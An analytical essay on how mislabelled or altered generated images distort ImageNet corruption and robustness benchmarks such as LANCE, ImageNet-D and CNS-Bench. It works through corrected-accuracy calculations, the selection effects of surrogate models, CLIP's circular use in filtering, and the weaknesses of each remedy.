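Mislabelled photographs do limited harm to a corruption benchmark, because the clean and corrupted versions share the error. Suppose 5% of the photographs have wrong labels and a model fails on all of them, before and after corruption. If its accuracy on the rest falls from 90% to 70%, its overall accuracy falls from 85.5% to 66.5%. The wrong labels therefore reduce the measured drop from 20 points to 19. An edit that destroys the object increases the measured drop, because it makes the label wrong only in the edited version.

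### Five ways a generated image can mislead

A generated test image usually has two labels, one for its class and one for the intended change, such as "snow". Either can be wrong, and a score can be misleading even when both are right.

| Failure | Example | Is the class label right? |
|---|---|---|
| The object is missing or malformed | A typewriter becomes a painting, so the picture labelled "space bar" has no space bar | No |
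| A second class appears | A cartoon of a dog also fits ImageNet's class "comic book" | Yes, but another answer is right too |
| The object's identity changes | A howler monkey becomes a sculpture | Doubtful |
| Other attributes change | Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also changes the person's apparent gender | Yes, but the cause of an error is unclear |
| Real-synthetic gap | A generated picture of an ordinary object in an ordinary place is harder than a photograph | Yes |

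The painting, sculpture and lifeguard examples come from LANCE. For the sculpture, Prabhu and colleagues report that ResNet-50's prediction changed from "howler monkey" to "chimpanzee". This may be a weakness in the model, but a sculpture can lack the fur and colour that distinguish the two animals.

Whether a changed object keeps its label depends partly on convention. Bansal and Grover generated images from 80 prompt templates, including ones for "toy", "origami" and "plushie" versions of every class. An origami goose would count as a goose in ImageNet-R, which deliberately includes toys and artworks, but not in a dataset of wildlife camera images.

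The lifeguard picture is less of a problem for ranking models than for finding their weaknesses. If the picture still shows the labelled object, a model that misses it has made a real error, but the tester can't attribute that error to the change of occupation.

### How invalid edits inflate an accuracy drop

A small share of invalid edits can account for much of a small drop. As an illustration, suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% on the original photographs to 72% on the edited ones. Suppose also that 5% of the edits are invalid and the tester always counts the model's answer to them as wrong. All the correct answers then come from the other 95% of the images, so

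accuracy on valid images = 72 / 0.95 = 75.8%

Accuracy drops by 4.2 points on valid images. The remaining 3.8 points, about half of the total drop, are an artefact. If 10% of the edits were invalid, accuracy on the valid images would be 80% and the whole drop would be an artefact.

The calculation assumes that the model never gives the original label for an invalid image. In practice, it may still answer "space bar" because the desk and the paper look right. If q is the share of invalid images and g is the model's accuracy on them,

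accuracy on valid images = (observed accuracy − q · g) / (1 − q)

If g is 40%, the corrected accuracy is (72 − 2) / 0.95, or 73.7%, so label errors account for only 1.7 of the 8 points. The 5% figure alone is therefore not enough to work out how much of a drop is real.

LANCE is a useful test case because participants in its human study found the original label plausible for 95% of the edited images. The table applies the harsher assumption, that every model fails on the other 5%, to the published accuracies. The last column is therefore an illustration, not a measured result.

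| Model | Original accuracy (%) | LANCE accuracy (%) | Published drop | Drop if 5% of edits are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 74.01 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 79.00 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 81.18 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 48.27 | 8.0 | 5.4 |

ConvNeXt's drop disappears, while about two thirds of CLIP's remains. The wrong labels probably have a smaller effect than this, since models may still predict the assigned label for some invalid images, and a few labels may have been doubtful before the edit. Even so, the published drops can't establish that LANCE's valid edits harm ConvNeXt.

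The correction is larger for accurate models because they have more correct answers to lose. This can change which model seems more robust. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 84% and another from 60% to 55%, so the first loses 6 points and the second loses 5. If 5% of the edits are invalid, correcting for them changes the drops to 1.6 and 2.1 points, and the second model now loses more. The order by accuracy stays the same as long as both models fail on every invalid image.

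### How selecting failures concentrates bad labels

ImageNet-D keeps only images that all its surrogate models misclassify, which raises the share of wrong labels much further. Suppose 200 of 10,000 generated images (2%) have wrong labels, and the surrogates all fail on those 200 and on 294 (3%) of the 9,800 correctly labeled images. The selected set then contains 494 images before any human check, and about 40% of them have wrong labels.

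In general, if the surrogates jointly fail on a share f of the valid images,

invalid share after selection = q / [q + (1 − q) · f]

Adding surrogates lowers f because fewer valid images defeat them all, but it doesn't remove the invalid images. If f falls from 3% to 1%, the invalid share rises to 67%. Adding surrogates may therefore make the test set less reliable even as it becomes harder.

A human check may only partly undo this concentration of invalid images. If checkers remove 90% of the invalid images and wrongly reject 5% of the valid ones, 20 invalid and about 279 valid images remain. The invalid share is then 6.7%, still more than three times the share in the original pool. Any doubtful labels that remain in ImageNet-D after its human check could have arisen in the same way.

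Zhang and colleagues report CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy on the original pool, which gives a rough upper limit on the share of bad labels there. If CLIP failed on every invalid image, at most about 4% of the images with unusual backgrounds could be invalid. That assumption is less safe than it seems, because a model similar to CLIP also processed the prompts.

### What people saw in generated ImageNet images

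Bansal and Grover's study compares labels on photographs with labels on unfiltered generated images. Bansal and Grover used Stable Diffusion 1.5 in three ways:

- From the class name, with a prompt such as "a photo of a goose".
- From a photograph alone, by feeding the generator CLIP's description of that photograph, as a list of numbers, in place of a text prompt.
- From both, by adding noise to a photograph and removing it again under a prompt that names the class.

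Twenty computer science graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, each looked at the same 40 pictures, which were photographs from ten ImageNet classes and generated images to match. The students did not know where each picture came from. For each one, they answered whether it contained the intended class and rated its quality from 1 to 5.

| | Photographs | From class name | From photograph alone | From both |
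|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the intended class (% of answers) | 96 | 86 | 54 | 85 |
| Quality | 4.52 | 4.2 | 2.96 | 3.8 |
| Diversity | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The figures of 86% and 85% suggest that naming the class matters far more than showing the generator an example, but the sample was tiny. If each method contributed ten pictures, a single picture that everyone rejected would lower that method's score by 10 points, which is as large as the difference between photographs and images made from class names. Having twenty students judge each picture makes the rating of that picture more reliable, but it adds no information about the thousands of other pictures the generator could make.

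The diversity scores measure how much the images within a class differ. They come from CLIP instead of people and cover a larger set of 100 classes. The images made from a photograph alone are the most diverse and the least likely to show the right class. An image of the wrong object differs from the rest of its class, so it raises the diversity score. High diversity in a generated test set is therefore evidence of good coverage only if someone has also checked the labels.

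The students did not see an original beside each picture, as the people in LANCE's study did, but they still knew the intended class. The generator is also several years old, so the 86% figure is weak evidence about current generators.

### A gap that correct labels do not close

Wrong labels explain only part of why generated images are hard to classify. Bansal and Grover tested classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and on 50,000 generated images. They then removed every image of either kind whose CLIP similarity to "a photo of a" plus the class name was below 0.3, and repeated the test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

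| Classifier | All photographs | All generated | Filtered photographs | Filtered generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3 | 55.9 | 90.8 | 73.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 88.5 | 66.2 | 94.4 | 82.3 |
| MaxViT-XL | 88.3 | 68.6 | 94.5 | 79.9 |
| CLIP, trained further on ImageNet | 81.3 | 64.1 | 90.7 | 78.4 |
| CLIP, without ImageNet training | 68.3 | 71.9 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, also trained on generated images | 80.4 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 97.0 |

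ResNeXt-101's accuracy is 23.4 points lower on the generated images than on the photographs. The students' answers allow a rough estimate of how much of this drop comes from wrong labels. If 4% of the photographs and 14% of the generated images were invalid, and the network failed on all of them, its accuracy on the valid ones would be 82.6% and 65.0%, which is still a gap of 17.6 points. Part of this gap comes from the prompts, which asked for tattoos, sketches and blurry photos as well as ordinary pictures, rather than from the images being synthetic.

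Adding generated images to the training data raised the same type of network's accuracy on new generated images from 55.9% to 89.0%. Most of the images must therefore contain something that identifies the class in the prompt, but they may still show the wrong object. In ImageNet, for example, a "drumstick" is a stick for playing a drum. If the generator always drew a chicken leg instead, a network trained on its images would learn to label chicken legs as drumsticks and would score well on new generated images.

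A ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet's training photographs correctly classified 78.4% of real ImageNet photographs, compared with 32.4% for one trained on 1.3 million generated images. When Bansal and Grover first fine-tuned the generator on all of ImageNet's training photographs, the second figure rose only to 38.1%.

Newer generators make more convincing pictures, but networks can still recognise them as generated. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, tried to match the content of real and generated images. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model described each photograph, and four generators made images from the descriptions: FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. The first three recreated the whole set, but HunyuanImage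 3.0 was so slow that it made only 1,000 images.

They then trained a classifier built on V-JEPA, a network that learns from unlabelled video, to tell photographs from generated images within each class. They chose V-JEPA because it had not been trained on ImageNet. The classifier separated the two almost perfectly, although many of the generated images look like photographs to people.

Such a result means that a network can treat generated images and photographs differently, but it doesn't identify the difference that the network used. That could be a fine texture or a trace of image compression that has no bearing on recognising a bear. Odunlami and colleagues demonstrated this different treatment by training a classifier on generated images with correct labels and photographs with reversed labels. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on generated images, which would have looked excellent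 in isolation, but as high as 99.25% on photographs.

They stress that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network. They also trained 90 ordinary network designs from 14 families on generated images only, then compared their errors on new generated images and on photographs. The two were strongly related. For Qwen-Image, one accounted for up to 92% of the variation in the other (r² of up to 0.92).

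This is good news for rankings, but the networks in the experiment had trained on generated images, whereas most benchmarked models train on photographs. The 90 designs also range from basic convolutional networks to more advanced ones, so a tester comparing five strong models could see much less agreement.

In their mathematics, Odunlami and colleagues also assume that a picture would get the same label whether a camera or a generator had made it. A picture of a dog labelled "bear" breaks this assumption. The gap they describe is therefore in addition to any labelling errors.

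### CLIP as prompt reader, filter and test subject

CLIP connects pictures with text, so it is useful at almost every stage of building a generated benchmark. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 use OpenCLIP, a separately trained model of the same type. The table shows where such models are used.

| Test images | Reads the prompt | Filters or selects images | Also tested |
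|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and Grover's filtered set | CLIP | CLIP | CLIP |
| LANCE | CLIP | CLIP | CLIP |
| ImageNet-D | OpenCLIP | Three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 | Other versions of CLIP |
| CNS-Bench | OpenCLIP | CLIP and DINOv2 | CLIP and DINOv2 |

The drumstick example shows why this is circular. Suppose CLIP's text encoder links "drumstick" mainly with chicken. The generator then draws a chicken leg, and a CLIP filter keeps the image because it matches the word. When CLIP is tested on that image, it predicts "drumstick" and is marked correct, while a ResNet that learned the class from photographs of drums predicts something else and is marked wrong. CLIP scores higher because it makes the same mistake that produced the image.

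The direction of the bias depends on how CLIP is used. Filtering with CLIP removes images that it doesn't match to the intended class, so the remaining images are easier for CLIP. If CLIP is instead the surrogate model for selecting failures, the benchmark keeps the images it misclassifies, which makes the test harder for related models. In ImageNet-D, using CLIP to encode the prompts may help the tested CLIP models while using it to select images hurts them, and their scores show only the combined effect.

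Bansal and Grover's results fit the idea that CLIP has an advantage on images made with its own text encoder. CLIP without ImageNet training was the least accurate classifier in the table on photographs, but on generated images it beat every other network that had not trained on such images. It was also the only one of these networks to score higher on generated images than on photographs, by 3.6 points. Bansal and Grover attribute this to the agreement between CLIP and a generator that contains part of it.

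Another possible reason is that CLIP without ImageNet training has not learned ImageNet's patterns, such as plates nearly always having food on them, and so loses less accuracy when a generator draws an empty plate. The version trained further on ImageNet lost 17.2 points, which fits this explanation too. Testing the same classifiers on images from a generator that doesn't use CLIP could separate the two explanations. Qwen-Image, for example, encodes its prompts with a vision-language model.

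The results from CNS-Bench are similarly ambiguous. The ten models with the lowest relative corruption errors all belong to the CLIP or DINOv2 families, which Dünkel and colleagues used in their filter. But these models were also trained on very large image collections, which could explain their low errors even if the filter had no effect. Some of them also lead only on the relative score. CLIP ViT-L/14, for example, has a plain mCE of 44.5, which is worse than ConvNeXt-B's 35.9.

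In LANCE, CLIP lost more accuracy than any other tested model, even though CLIP also filtered the images. LANCE's directional filter does not require CLIP to recognise the labelled object. Using CLIP both to filter images and as a tested model therefore does not prove that its score is inflated, but a benchmark that does so should also report results with an unrelated filter.

### What each remedy misses

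Researchers have tried four main remedies, and each leaves different errors in place.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks | Missing, malformed or wrong objects | Doubtful objects that seem plausible beside their label; the real-synthetic gap |
| Automatic filters | Images that clearly don't match their class | Errors that the filtering model shares; filters also discard valid, hard images |
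| Edit-free controls | Damage from inversion or generation | Damage that occurs only when the prompt changes |
| Reused masks | Unwanted changes to the object | A second class or visible flaws in the background |

An automatic filter can strongly favour easy images. When Bansal and Grover filtered real photographs, ResNeXt-101's accuracy on them rose from 79.3% to 90.8%. Even if 4% of the photographs were mislabelled and the filter removed them all, accuracy would rise only to 82.6%, so most of the gain must come from discarding correctly labelled photographs that were hard to recognise.

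Filtering only the edited images and comparing them with unfiltered originals can hide a real drop in accuracy, so the same filter has to apply to both. CNS-Bench does this by keeping a picture only if all its versions pass.

Controls without edits, such as LANCE's reconstructed photographs, can give good results even when the edits are bad. A better control would make an edit of similar size that should not affect the classifier, such as replacing one ordinary wall with another. People would still have to check that the object is intact, since an edit meant to change only the background can also damage the object.

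Masking the object so that the generator can't change it, as in ImageNet-E's background edits, is the strongest safeguard against losing the object or changing its identity. But the mask also prevents many of the changes that make generative models attractive, such as making a teapot wooden or putting snow on a dog's fur, and the generator can still draw another animal behind the labelled one. Gen4Seg protects the background instead, so the object may still change until it no longer matches its label.

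Of the four checks, only human review can directly test whether a person would accept the label, but the result depends on what people are asked. Zhang and colleagues wanted each ImageNet-D image to show a single class, yet the two questions they asked crowdworkers concerned only the labelled object, so a worker could truthfully approve a picture of a ladle that also contained a salad bowl. Asking people to name everything they see, without showing them the label, would catch more of these cases, but it would be difficult for ImageNet's many dog breeds, which most people can't name even in a clear photograph.

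The number of images checked also matters. If 5% of the edits are invalid, a random sample of 50 images gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether invalid edits explain none or all of an 8-point drop. A sample of 400 reduces the margin to about 2 points, and one person could check it in a little over an hour at ten seconds per image.
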